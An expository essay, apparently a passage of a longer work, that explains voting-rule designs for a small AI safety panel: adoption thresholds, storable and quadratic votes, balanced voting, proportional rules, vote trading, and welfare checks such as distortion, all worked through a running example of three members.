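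In a large group with independent preferences, one fixed threshold can do almost as well as a different one for each option. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and about two thirds have preferences like those of A and B, while one third have preferences like C's. About 667 will vote for the licence, and everyone will vote for the audit over reporting. Requiring 75% for every option blocks the licence but lets the audit pass. But the designer could have predicted the welfare-best option without a vote, since the mix of preferences in such a large group is almost certain.

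Fixed thresholds may fail in a group of any size when an accident or a test result shifts many members' views at once. Suppose any of these four patterns of support could occur.

| Circumstances | Favour licence | Favour audit | Favour reporting | Welfare-best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 90% | 10% | 0% | Licence |
| Near miss | 70% | 20% | 10% | Audit |
| Quiet period | 5% | 35% | 60% | Audit |
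| Strong evidence of safety | 0% | 10% | 90% | Reporting |

After a near miss, a fixed threshold must be above 70% to stop the licence. In a quiet period, it must be no higher than 40% to let the audit pass, since only 40% of members prefer the audit to reporting. No single threshold meets both conditions. Thresholds of 80% for the licence and 30% for the audit give the right result in all four cases.

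Calculating the best thresholds is harder when preferences are correlated, because a close vote is evidence about the circumstances. Gershkov and colleagues extend their method to this case, but need stronger assumptions about how preferences differ between circumstances. A fixed threshold can still work if news raises or lowers everyone's position on the scale in the same proportion. In one such example, the best threshold stays at about 63%.

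A body's rules can also set different thresholds for different circumstances. Missouri requires a referendum for tax increases above $70 million, but the legislature can approve such an increase by a two-thirds majority if the governor declares an emergency. A safety panel could likewise use a different threshold after a serious AI accident, if it agreed beforehand on what counts as serious and who decides.

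### The two-thirds estimate

Gershkov and colleagues use income data to show how a designer might estimate a threshold. They consider decisions where richer people want a higher level of something, such as public spending. In a large group, the best threshold for stopping at the lower level is then the share of people whose income is below the mean.

This share is more than half, because a few very high incomes pull the mean above the median. If incomes follow a lognormal distribution, the share can be calculated from the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1. For the range of 0.25 to 0.55 that the researchers give for Western democracies, their formula produces thresholds of about 59% to 70%, although the paper reports 58% to 68%. For the United States, with a coefficient of 0.45, the threshold is about two thirds.

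Here two thirds of voters must agree to stop at the lower level, so just over a third can push spending up. This is not an argument for the familiar rule that a change needs a two-thirds majority. The gain over simple majority may be modest. In the researchers' example of a public good, simple majority would achieve about 91% of the highest possible welfare if people's valuations were as unequal as American incomes.

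The estimate does not help determine what majority a safety rule should need, because there is little reason to think that people's stakes in AI safety are distributed like income. A panel would need its own data on, for example, compliance costs and the harm different groups would suffer in an accident.

### Semi-flexible majority rules

The designer needs less information when members are of only two known types. *Flexible Majority Rules in democracyville* (Gersbach, 2017) surveys rules in which the required majority depends on the proposal. One version selects the level of a public good that maximizes welfare, even if no one knows in advance how many members are of each type.

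Suppose a body of three is setting the budget of a public institute that tests AI models, and the members share the cost equally. If the budget is *x* million, each member's utility is

*t* × √*x* − *x*/3,

where *t* is 4 for members who value testing highly and 2 for the others. The designer calculates the best budget for every possible mix of members.

| Members with the high value | Best budget | Votes needed to raise the budget to this level |
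|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 million | None (starting point) |
| 1 | 16 million | 1 |
| 2 | 25 million | 2 |
| 3 | 36 million | 3 |

If A and B have the high value and C has the low one, the first two increases pass and the third fails because C votes against it. The budget is then 25 million, and total utility is 25. Under simple majority, A and B would choose 36 million, and total utility would be 24.

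However, one member can raise the budget from 9 to 16 million even when the other two object. Gersbach and Tejada (2024), in *Semi-flexible majority rules for public good provision*, add a second stage to deal with this. The result of the first stage becomes the default, and the members vote again from the highest budget downwards. In this stage, a budget needs at least a majority to end the voting, and some budgets need unanimity. In the example, 36 million fails because it needs three votes, and 25 million then passes with two.

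This only partly answers the objection. If only A has the high value, A can still make 16 million the default in the first stage. No budget then gets enough votes in the second stage, so the default stands. Gersbach and Tejada suggest repeating the second stage until something passes. They also show that if each ballot is a small burden, the members may agree to adopt the default to save time. Either way, the majority would approve a budget it cannot prevent.

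The second stage is more useful when the first one changes people's minds. Members with the low value might want a larger institute once they see how many others support it, and the second stage lets them vote for one.

The method finds the best budget because, with two known types, the number of yes votes reveals everyone's utility. Gersbach and Tejada prove that no Bayesian incentive compatible rule can always find the best level when there are three or more types. Suppose *t* could be 1, 2 or 4, and a member with a value of 2 expects the other two members to have a value of 1 each. If the body chose the best budget for the reported values, an honest report would lead to a budget of 4 million and a utility of 2.67 for this member. Reporting a value of 4 would lead to 9 million and a utility of 3, so the member would exaggerate.

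### Whom high thresholds protect

In *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules. She argues that they usually favour the status quo and may preserve old injustices, that the choice of threshold is arbitrary, and that the minority with a veto is at least as likely to be powerful as vulnerable. She would rather protect minorities through public deliberation and delays before a decision takes effect.

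Her first criticism applies when every change needs a large majority. Some American states have such rules for taxes. The Nebraska legislature can raise property taxes in line with inflation by simple majority, but it needs a three-quarters majority for larger increases of up to 5% and a referendum for anything above that. These rules protect taxpayers from increases but don't protect people who would suffer if a service were underfunded.

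The thresholds in *Optimal Voting Rules* depend on the content of each option, not on whether it is current law, so the status quo has no special advantage. In the running example, the licence would need three votes even if it were already in force, so C would be protected from it and could end it alone.

Who gets this protection depends on whether the voting starts with the strictest or the loosest rule. Suppose the first option voted on needs three votes and the second needs two. If the body starts with the strictest rule, the licence fails and the audit passes. If it starts with the loosest, nobody votes for reporting and only C votes for the audit, because A and B are waiting for the licence, which then wins by default.

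A body can safely reverse the order if it converts the thresholds. The licence needs all three votes when it comes first, so when it comes last, any one member must be able to stop the process before it reaches the licence. The threshold therefore becomes one vote for the audit and two for reporting, and C's vote is again enough to adopt the audit.

Strict rules should need a large majority only if they could cause the largest losses. If people exposed to AI accidents would lose far more from weak rules than developers would from strict ones, then a weak rule such as reporting should be the option that needs near-unanimous support.

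The body can also use the formula to rebut the charge that thresholds are arbitrary, but only if it can defend its estimates. The formula is less useful for dealing with powerful minorities. If C were the largest company in the industry instead of a small developer, the same estimated loss would give it the same veto. The calculation also leaves out anyone without a seat, so the public's losses count only if a panel member shares them.

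A body should therefore publish its estimates with the thresholds and revise both as evidence comes in. Any revision should apply only to later decisions. Otherwise A and B could outvote C to lower the licence's threshold to two, and then adopt the licence.

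## Voting on several safety rules with a limited stock of votes

Adoption thresholds can reflect only what a body already knows about its members' gains and losses. If the body has several rules to decide, it can also let members show which ones matter most by giving each member a few extra votes to use where they choose. Members cannot then present every rule as vital, because a vote used on one rule cannot be used on another.

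Suppose A, B and C must decide on two proposals. An *approval rule* would require developers to get permission for major updates to released models. An *access rule* would require developers to let outside researchers test their models. A's research depends on that access, while B sees it as a slight security risk. The table shows what each member gains or loses if a proposal passes.

| | Approval rule | Access rule |
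|---|---|---|
| Member A | +0.2 | +1 |
| Member B | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Member C | −1 | −0.2 |
| Total | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Under simple majority, the approval rule passes by two votes to one and the access rule fails by the same margin, so total welfare is −0.6. The opposite decisions would give +0.6.

Now suppose each member has a regular vote on each proposal and one bonus vote, which counts as much as a regular vote. A coin toss settles ties. A uses theirs on the access rule, and C uses theirs on the approval rule. B cares equally about both rules and could use the bonus vote on either.

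| B's bonus vote goes to | Approval rule, yes to no | Access rule, yes to no | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | 3 to 2, passes | 2 to 2, coin toss | −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3 |
| Access rule | 2 to 2, coin toss | 2 to 3, fails | −0.3 + 0 = −0.3 |

The bonus votes halve the loss wherever B uses one. If each bonus vote counted as one and a half regular votes, the total would rise to 0, because the two proposals would both pass or both fail.

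Bonus votes, like a scale from 0 to 1, do not reflect how much each member has at stake overall. The method therefore works best when members have roughly equal stakes over the whole series.

### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella introduced this method under the name "storable votes". Casella (2011) analyses a version with one bonus vote per member in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*. Members vote on a known series of unrelated proposals, one after another. They know their own gains and losses but not one another's, and they can see who still has a bonus vote.

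Members vote sincerely on each yes-or-no proposal, so they only have to decide when to use the bonus. Casella proves that there is always an equilibrium in which each member uses the bonus on the proposal they care about most. If the others do this, a member expects to face as many bonus votes on any later proposal as on the current one, and so has no reason to hurry or wait for any reason other than a proposal's importance. The proof assumes that gains and losses are independent across members and proposals, and that members are as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it.

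A bonus vote helps a member on one proposal, but the other members' bonus votes hurt that member on the other proposals. With three members, three proposals and simple majority, each member gets the result they want on a given proposal 75% of the time. Under Casella's formulas, giving each member a bonus vote equal to one regular vote raises this to 80.6% for the member's top priority and lowers it to 69.4% for each of the other two. A member benefits only if their top priority matters more to them than the other two combined.

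If intensities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a member's highest, middle and lowest intensities average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The gain and the loss then cancel exactly, and bonus votes do no better than simple majority.

Larger groups benefit more easily. Let *n* be an odd number of members and *T* the number of proposals. Casella proves that a suitable bonus vote raises expected welfare if a member's highest intensity, divided by their average intensity, is expected to be greater than

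*T*(*n* + 1) / (*T*(*n* − 1) + 2).

With three proposals, this figure is 1.5 for three members, 1.29 for five and 1.13 for eleven. When the number of members is even, some value of the bonus vote always raises welfare, because simple majority leaves many ties to chance.

The bonus should not be worth too much. For an even number of members, the proof covers bonuses worth less than 4/(*n* − 2) regular votes, which is half a vote in a group of ten. This limit is stricter than necessary. In Casella's calculations for three proposals and evenly spread intensities, a bonus worth a full vote beat simple majority for every group size from two to 21 except three, where the two methods tied.

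### Letting a chair set the order

When the proposals are unrelated, the chair cannot use the voting order to choose which options face each other, as a chair can on a single issue. But the chair might try to exhaust other participants' bonus votes before calling a vote on the proposal the chair cares about most.

Casella finds that the order matters in a different way, because the other members can infer from it where the chair will use the bonus. Suppose three members have two proposals and everyone knows that the chair puts the more important one first. The other members then avoid competing with the chair by using their bonus on that proposal only if it matters to them at least one and a half times as much as the other. As a result, they use it there a third of the time instead of half. The chair gains a little, and in this example the others lose about 1% of their expected utility.

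There is also always an equilibrium in which voters learn nothing from the order and the results are the same as under a random order. In every case that Casella calculated, the chair's power had little effect on total welfare. However, the chair in this model announces the whole order in advance and cannot add or drop proposals. Casella leaves the question of how proposals are chosen for later work, so a safety panel should still fix the list before it hands out bonus votes.

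### The laboratory test

Casella tested the method on 112 students at New York University, in groups of three or four. Each group voted on three proposals per round, over many rounds. A computer gave each participant a value between −100 and 100 for each proposal, and participants earned money when a decision went their way. In some rounds the computer chose the order of the proposals, and in others a member of the group did.

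Participants found it easy to follow the basic strategy of using the bonus on their most important proposal. They failed to do so in only 8% of rounds when the computer set the order and 10% when a chair did. About 40% of chairs always put their top priority in the same place, but the other members did not seem to notice.

The next table shows how much of the possible gain over random decisions each method should achieve in theory when the order carries no information.

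| Group size | Simple majority | With a bonus vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Four | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The actual payoffs closely matched these predictions, even when a chair set the order. Chairs' payoffs differed from those of other members by less than 1%. Mistakes did little harm because most people still used the bonus on a proposal important to them. If they had all used it on their least important proposal, their share of the possible gain would have been 12% lower in groups of three and 20% lower in groups of four.

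Small panels may not benefit from bonus votes. In the experiment, where values were evenly spread, three-member groups gained nothing from them. The bonus votes help in the example with A, B and C because A and C each care five times as much about one proposal as about the other.

### Permanent minorities

Casella's model also assumes that members who disagree on one proposal may well agree on the next, but on a safety panel the same people may lose every time. If A and B always vote together against C and each member has a single bonus vote, C can at best force a tie on one proposal, to be settled by a coin toss, and only if A and B use their bonus votes on other proposals.

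*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) examines groups with a permanent minority whose members can accumulate votes. The minority wins only when it cares a lot and the majority cares little, since the majority can otherwise outvote it. Compared with simple majority voting, total welfare either falls slightly or rises. Experiments confirmed these predictions.

*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used survey answers to simulate elections with a bonus vote. When the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, there was an 85% to 95% chance that total welfare increased.

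### Linking many decisions

A single bonus vote shows only which proposal a member cares about most. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows how a body that makes many similar decisions can learn much more. It uses the earlier example of two members who each value a reform at −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. A majority vote on one such reform gives an average combined value to the two members of 0.75.

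Now suppose they have 100 independent decisions of this kind. Each member must report each of the four values exactly 25 times. The body then treats the reports as true and chooses the option with the higher total in each decision.

Members can no longer report a 2 every time. A member who reports a 2 when the true value is 1 must report a lower value somewhere else. Swapping the reports for a true 2 and a true 1 would make the member more likely to win on the decision that matters less, so reporting both correctly is better. If all reports were honest, the average total would be 0.875.

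The quotas force some false reports, because a member's true values will rarely fall into four equal groups. On average, members would have to misreport almost a third of their values with four decisions, but about 7% with 100. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of wrong decisions approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, and that this holds for many other kinds of group decision. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate honesty, but the theorem still holds.

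These assumptions are hard for a safety panel to meet. It would need dozens of decisions with the same known distribution of gains and losses, and one member's values could not depend on another's. A panel usually decides a handful of rules that differ greatly in importance. A new accident could also make every proposal seem urgent in the same year, but the quotas would still force members to call a fixed share of them unimportant.

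### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets members express finer differences in preference than a single bonus vote does. A member spends *x*² credits to cast *x* votes on a proposal. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who casts four votes for one option, three against another and one for a third, spending 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits.

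The first vote on a proposal costs one credit, the second costs three more and the third another five. Members buy votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them, so someone who cares five times as much should buy about five times as many. Georgescu and colleagues cite a proof by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl that only a quadratic price leads to the best result for welfare, if everyone agrees on the chance that an extra vote will change the outcome.

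In the original version, members buy votes with money, and the proceeds are shared among the other members. Richer members can therefore buy more votes, but the rising price limits their advantage. A member who spends 100 times as much on a proposal gets only ten times as many votes on it. A body can remove the advantage of wealth by giving every member the same number of credits to divide among several proposals.

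Suppose A, B and C each get 26 credits to spend on the approval and access rules, can buy fractions of a vote, and vote in proportion to their intensities.

| | Votes on the approval rule | Votes on the access rule | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | +1 | +5 | 1 + 25 |
| Member B | +3.6 | −3.6 | 13 + 13 |
| Member C | −5 | −1 | 25 + 1 |
| Total | −0.4 | +0.4 | |

The approval rule fails and the access rule passes, which gives the best possible total of 0.6. But the margins are narrow because equal budgets give B too much influence. All three voters have 26 credits, although B has only 0.4 at stake over the two proposals, while A and C each have 1.2. If B's votes were in the same proportion to intensity as the others', B would cast only one vote on each proposal.

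B can also do better by concentrating votes. If B expects the others to vote as in the table, B can spend 25 credits on five votes for the approval rule and the last credit on one vote against the access rule. Both proposals then pass, which improves B's result from −0.2 to 0 but lowers total welfare from 0.6 to 0.

This is easier in a small group, where members may know one another's views and each has a good chance of changing the result. According to *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl's proof of approximate efficiency applies to large populations, so a panel of three or eleven cannot rely on it.

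Members can also collude to get more votes from the same credits. If two members each spend 25 credits on a different proposal, each proposal gets five votes. If each member instead splits those credits evenly between the two proposals, each proposal gets about 7.1 votes for the same total of 50 credits. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) finds the same increase, by a factor of √2. With ten members colluding this way, the factor would be √10, or about 3.2. The essay *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* also points out that a colluding group's advantage keeps growing with its size.

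Either member could break the deal by accepting the other's help and spending all 25 credits on their own proposal. They are less likely to do so if they expect to need each other again. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* therefore recommends changing the group of voters often. A standing safety committee cannot easily do that, and its members have plenty of time to form such partnerships.

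Storable votes avoid some of these problems because members have fewer choices to make. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) compared the two methods using California residents' preferences on four proposals for the 2016 ballot. In 10,000 simulated elections for each of two samples, both methods produced higher expected welfare than majority voting. Quadratic voting produced the higher average welfare, but it also let minorities win more often when this lowered total welfare. A later version of the study, *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020), adds that both methods reduced inequality in how well voters did.

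For a small panel, one bonus vote per member is the safer choice. It loses some information about how strongly members feel, but they can understand it immediately and have less room for the kind of calculation that helped B.

### Whether to permit a system, and on what terms

Some decisions determine what must be decided next. A panel might first decide whether to permit AI agents that can spend money without a person's approval. If it permits them, it must choose between a spending limit and compulsory insurance. If it bans them, it must choose between a temporary and a permanent ban.

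*Balanced Voting* (Gersbach and Wickramage, 2015) proposes a method for such pairs. Members may vote or abstain on the basic question. Only those who abstained or voted on the losing side may then vote on the terms.

In the model, every member gains 1 if the panel chooses the terms they prefer. Some members also gain a large amount, *H*, if the panel decides the basic question their way, while the others gain a small amount, ε. Members know only their own preferences. If *H* is greater than 1 and ε is small enough, members who could gain *H* vote on the basic question and the others save their votes for the terms. In a group of three, ε must be at most 0.75, and this limit falls as the group grows.

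Suppose C's business depends on these agents, while A and B mildly prefer a ban. Only C votes on the basic question, so the panel permits the agents. A and B then set the terms. If *H* is 5 and ε is 0.2, C gains 5 from the basic decision, and A and B lose 0.4 in total. A and B would have imposed the ban under simple majority rule.

If two members have strong views and agree, the third member chooses the terms alone. If the two disagree, a coin toss settles the basic question, and the loser and the third member vote on the terms. If nobody has strong views, everyone abstains at first and then votes on both questions, as under simple majority.

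Gersbach and Wickramage compared balanced voting with three other methods for groups of three to 1,000 members: simple majority, a version of storable votes with one vote for the two questions, and "minority voting", in which only the losers of the first vote can take part in the second. Balanced voting produced the highest expected welfare when *H* and the group were large enough and ε was small enough. It can do worse when nearly everyone has strong views, because it takes the second vote away from many members without separating those who care from those who don't.

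The model also assumes that people with strong views get *H* whatever the terms are. In practice, opponents of the agents who lose the first vote could demand a spending limit of one cent, which would amount to a ban. A panel that uses this method should therefore agree on the possible terms before the first vote and make sure that each is consistent with the basic decision.

Gersbach and Wickramage discuss other safeguards. Someone has to decide which questions count as basic. If too few people are eligible to vote on the terms, the body can add some of the earlier winners, chosen by lot. Gersbach and Wickramage also suggest requiring unanimous agreement before a body adopts the method, because members may resent losing a vote.

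### When simple voting is still the best choice

All these methods require members to give up influence on one decision to gain influence on another. *Preference Intensities in Repeated Collective Decision-Making* (Drexl and Kleiner, 2014) examines when this trade-off increases welfare. In its model, two members repeatedly accept or reject a proposal. Each knows only their own gain or loss, which is independent of the other member's and of earlier decisions. Under certain conditions, no rule that takes account of how strongly members feel can produce more welfare than simple voting, however many decisions there are and however patient the members are.

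Suppose two members disagree about a proposal, and their intensities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Always siding with the member who cares more would raise total welfare by an average of 1/6, compared with always rejecting such proposals. But to keep members honest, the winner has to give up future influence worth as much as the loser's loss, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. The loser cannot receive that influence as compensation, because losers would then have a reason to exaggerate how much they care. The lost influence is worth 1/3 on average, twice the gain from better decisions.

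The main condition is that each member must do best by reporting honestly, even if they learn the other's current preference first. Storable votes fail this condition because a member who discovered that the other agreed with them on the most important proposal would save the bonus for something else. Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas also make honesty best only on average, which explains much of the difference between the two results.

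Drexl and Kleiner also assume that the hazard rate does not fall as preferences become stronger. The hazard rate at a given value is the chance that a member's value is close to it, given that it is at least that high. Bell-shaped and evenly spread values meet this condition. The condition can fail when most rules matter little to a member but a few could be ruinous, which is when bonus votes help most in Casella's model.

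The result covers rules that never overrule both members when they agree. If members are equally likely to gain or lose a given amount, it also covers all rules that don't use chance. In that case, a rule could beat simple voting only by sometimes using a lottery and sometimes rejecting what both members want, and few public bodies would accept either.

Drexl and Kleiner leave open whether the result holds for more than two members. The result therefore gives two regulators who know each other well a good reason to keep to simple votes, but it is weaker evidence against bonus votes on a larger panel whose members are unsure of one another's views.

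### Giving minorities a share of the decisions

A panel may want to protect a permanent minority without measuring how strongly its members feel. Under majority voting, a united group of 51% can win every decision and leave the other 49% with nothing. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) address this problem in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. They look for rules under which a group with a given share of the members gets about that share of the decisions. In each round, members say which of two or more options they approve of.

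One such rule, Sequential Phragmén, adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in the 1890s. Each decision creates one unit of burden, which supporters of the chosen option share. The body chooses the option that minimizes the largest burden on any of its supporters, so people who have won less get priority.

Suppose A and B approve the strict version of three successive rules and C approves the loose version.

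1. On the first rule, the strict version would give A and B a burden of 0.5 each and the loose version would give C a burden of 1. The strict version wins.
2. On the second rule, the strict version would bring A and B up to 1 each and the loose version would bring C up to 1, so there is a tie.
3. On the third rule, whichever side lost the tie wins.

A and B get their way on two rules and C on one, in proportion to their numbers.

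Chandak and colleagues study two other rules. The Method of Equal Shares gives everyone the same budget, and the supporters of each decision pay a fixed price for it. Proportional Approval Voting gives 1 point for each member's first approved decision, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and chooses the series of decisions with the most points. In the example, two strict rules and one loose one give 4 points (1.5 + 1.5 + 1), while three strict rules give only 3.67.

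The rules offer guarantees of different strengths. Under a *collective* guarantee, a decision counts towards a group's share if any member approves it. Under an *individual* guarantee, at least one member must approve enough decisions to make up the whole share. Suppose two of four members always agree over eight decisions, which entitles them to four. The collective guarantee would be met even if each of them approved only two decisions, provided the two pairs did not overlap.

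| Rule | What the body must know in advance | Groups that agree on every decision | Groups that agree on only some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Collective | Collective |
| Method of Equal Shares | Number of decisions | Individual | None |
| Proportional Approval Voting | All preferences | Individual | Individual |

A group whose members agree on only some decisions is entitled to a smaller share. For example, if 40% of the members agree on half the decisions, they should get their way on about 20% of all decisions. Sequential Phragmén suits a standing panel best, because the panel rarely knows what it will have to decide next year.

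Chandak and colleagues also tested the voting rules on the Moral Machine data about self-driving cars. They trained one model per country to predict the moral judgements of its people, then had the models vote on new dilemmas. The resulting decisions satisfied the countries more equally than those of a single model trained on everyone's answers.

Proportional rules work poorly when members care more about some decisions than others. C is certain to win one decision in three, but it may be one that hardly matters to C. If the ruinous rule comes up first, A and B win that vote. Proportional rules can also lower total welfare when all members have the same stakes, because each decision C wins pleases one member and disappoints two. In larger groups, members can gain priority in later decisions by not approving an option that will win anyway. A panel that cares mainly about fairness over many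 years may accept these drawbacks, but one that wants to prevent a few severe losses would do better with bonus votes or high thresholds.

### Trading votes

Members can also link decisions informally. In the example with the approval and access rules, A could promise to vote against the approval rule if C votes for the access rule. The approval rule would then fail and the access rule would pass, which raises total welfare from −0.6 to 0.6. A and C each gain 0.8 from the deal, while B loses 0.4.

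The same trade can do harm if B cares more about the two rules. Suppose B gains 1 from the approval rule and loses 1 from the access rule. Simple majority now gives a total of 0.2. A and C have the same reasons to trade as before and don't need to consider B. B loses 2 from the trade, which lowers the total to −0.2.

*Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) models trades between two members of a group of eleven. Each trader knows how preferences are distributed in the group but not what the other wants, and offers a trade only if they expect to gain from it. Jones then calculates how many of the offered trades would be expected to benefit the whole group.

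| How strongly members care | Trades that benefit the group |
|---|---|
| Most care strongly about both issues | None |
| Most care little about either issue | About 24.5% |
| On each issue, half are strongly opposed and half barely in favour | About 95% |
| Preferences from a survey of American voters | About 38.5% |

The survey covered government action on inequality and the level of government regulation. Most trades on these issues would have lowered total welfare by overriding the majority. In the case where 95% of trades were beneficial, the benefit shrank when Jones let all members trade, because each trade was then less likely to change the result.

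In this model, the trades that help the traders most also help the group most, so members who traded only on their highest priorities would do less damage. But a panel cannot enforce this restraint. Bonus votes let A and C concentrate their influence without anyone voting against their own preferences. A secret ballot also discourages trades, because neither partner can check whether the other kept the promise.

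## Checking whether the procedure raised welfare

A body that has tried bonus votes, higher thresholds or a new order of ballots will want to know whether its members ended up better off in total. Reviewers usually start with the vote count, but it doesn't measure total welfare.

### What a vote count reveals

Suppose a body replaces an old rule with a new one, everyone votes sincerely, and utilities are measured from 0 to 1 on a scale that means the same for each member. Each supporter of the new rule gains, and each opponent loses, between 0 and 1. If a share *p* of the members votes for the new rule, the average gain lies between −(1 − *p*) and *p*.

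| Share in favour | Lowest possible average gain | Highest possible average gain | The change lowers welfare if opponents' average loss exceeds supporters' average gain by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | −0.49 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Two thirds | −0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 90% | −0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 99% | −0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |

The larger the majority for a change, the less average utility can fall, but only a unanimous vote proves that it rose. In the running example, replacing the audit with the licence wins two thirds of the votes and lowers average utility by 0.27. This is close to the largest loss possible with that majority, because C loses ten times as much as A and B each gain.

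### Adding what members think of the existing rule

A reviewer can narrow the range by finding out how well off members are under their current rule. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) works out how much this helps, assuming that utilities are comparable between people and lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone has to vote and votes for the policy they prefer.

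If the audit is the existing rule, A and B each have a utility of 0.9 and C has 1. The reviewer knows these figures and the votes, but not what the licence would be worth to anyone. A and B voted for the licence, so it must be worth between 0.9 and 1 to each of them. C voted against it, so its value to C could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The licence's total therefore lies between 1.8 and 3, compared with 2.8 for the audit. From the votes alone, the reviewer could tell only that the change in total welfare was between −1 and +2. Knowing the audit's utilities narrows that range to between −1 and +0.2.

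The range still includes zero, and Manski shows that it always will unless the vote is unanimous. He therefore favours the choice with the smaller maximum loss. The group could lose at most 0.2 by keeping the audit but could lose 1 by adopting the licence, so it should keep the audit. More generally, under this approach a group adopts a new rule if the rule's share of the vote is greater than members' average utility under the old one. Here the vote share is 0.67 and the average utility is 0.93. If the average were 0.3, a proposal with 31% support would pass.

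Manski knows of no voting procedure that sets its threshold this way. Ordinary two-thirds rules do not depend on how well the existing policy is working.

His threshold depends on where the scale ends, which is a weakness. Suppose the body gives a utility of 1 to an imagined ideal rule twice as good as anything on the list. Everyone's other utilities are then halved, and the average under the audit falls to 0.47. The same two votes would now be enough to adopt the licence, although C's loss is still five times A's and B's combined gain.

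The reviewer can learn more by asking members again once the licence is in force, when they can score it from experience, as they once scored the audit. But an accident or a fall in the cost of testing could also have changed their scores.

Manski's assumption that everyone votes also matters. He quotes the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who argued that people with little at stake are less likely to vote, so elections take some account of the intensity of preferences. A small panel's votes are less likely to do this, because members usually vote as part of their job.

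### The worst case for a set of rankings

Another way to judge a decision is by how bad it could have been. A voting rule's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best attainable welfare to the welfare the rule delivers, given the ballots people cast. The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a welfare loss that can't be detected from voters' rankings alone. Half the voters slightly prefer option *a* to option *b*, but value both at about 1/2. The other half value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. The average utility is about 1/4 for *a* and 3/4 for *b*, so a rule that picks *a* delivers only about a third of the attainable welfare.

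Such calculations need a common scale, so many researchers assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) shows that without any such restriction, no rule based on rankings can guarantee much more welfare than picking an option at random.

Most research on distortion looks for the worst case over every possible set of rankings. A reviewer has only one set, and Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, give a fast method for finding the exact worst case for that set. They prove that the worst case always occurs when each member values some number of their top options equally and the rest at zero, so the method has to check only these patterns.

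The table applies this to the running example and gives the worst case on the scale used so far, where each member's best option is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0.

| Rule adopted | Actual ratio of best welfare to delivered welfare | Worst case, best option 1 and worst 0 | Worst case, utilities add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Audit | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Reporting | 3.1 | No limit | No limit |

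The licence has the safest worst case on both scales, even though the audit is the better choice. Low distortion therefore limits how bad a body's choice can be, but it doesn't show that the body chose well.

The worst case is more useful if the reviewer asks the members whether it matches their preferences. The licence's figure of 2.5 comes from a case in which A and B value all three rules equally and C cares only about the audit. Asking A and B would rule this case out, because they strongly dislike reporting. The figure of 1.5 requires A and B to like the audit exactly as much as the licence. This is nearly true, so the reviewer should take that figure seriously.

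### When people are less consistent about close choices

These worst cases assume that a person who barely prefers the licence votes for it as reliably as one who would be ruined without it. Real choices are often less consistent when little is at stake. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, use a standard model in which someone who values one option *d* more than another votes for it with probability

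1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where a higher β means more consistent choices.

In a large body where two thirds of the members are like A and B and one third are like C, the winner would depend on β. If β is 5, members like A and B vote for the licence only 62% of the time, while members like C almost always vote for the audit, so the audit wins with 58% of the vote. If β is 20, members like A and B vote for the licence 88% of the time, and it wins with 59%. The result changes at a β of about 11, when members like A and B vote for the licence 75% of the time.

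Random choices by people who hardly care can thus bring intensity into the result without anyone calculating or knowing anything about the others. They also limit the worst case. If an option gets at least half the votes against another, Alipour and Goyal show that the loser's welfare is at most

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times the winner's. The limit is twice as high if the winner never faced the best option, but beat another option that had beaten it. One of these two cases always applies to a three-option amendment vote with sincere voters.

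| β | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 0.1 | Limit after a direct win | Limit after a chain of two wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The limits don't grow with the number of options. By contrast, choosing the option with the most first-choice votes can do much worse as the list gets longer, because similar options split the vote.

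The results apply to very large electorates, so they guarantee nothing about a panel of three. Committee members who study a question for weeks may also choose consistently even when they hardly care, which would make β high and the guarantee weak. The model doesn't account for strategic voting. Alipour and Goyal also point out that voters in the model respond to differences in utility, while distortion measures ratios. If β is 5 and everyone values one option at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first is twice as good but gets only 51% of the vote.

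### The US Senate's 99–1 vote

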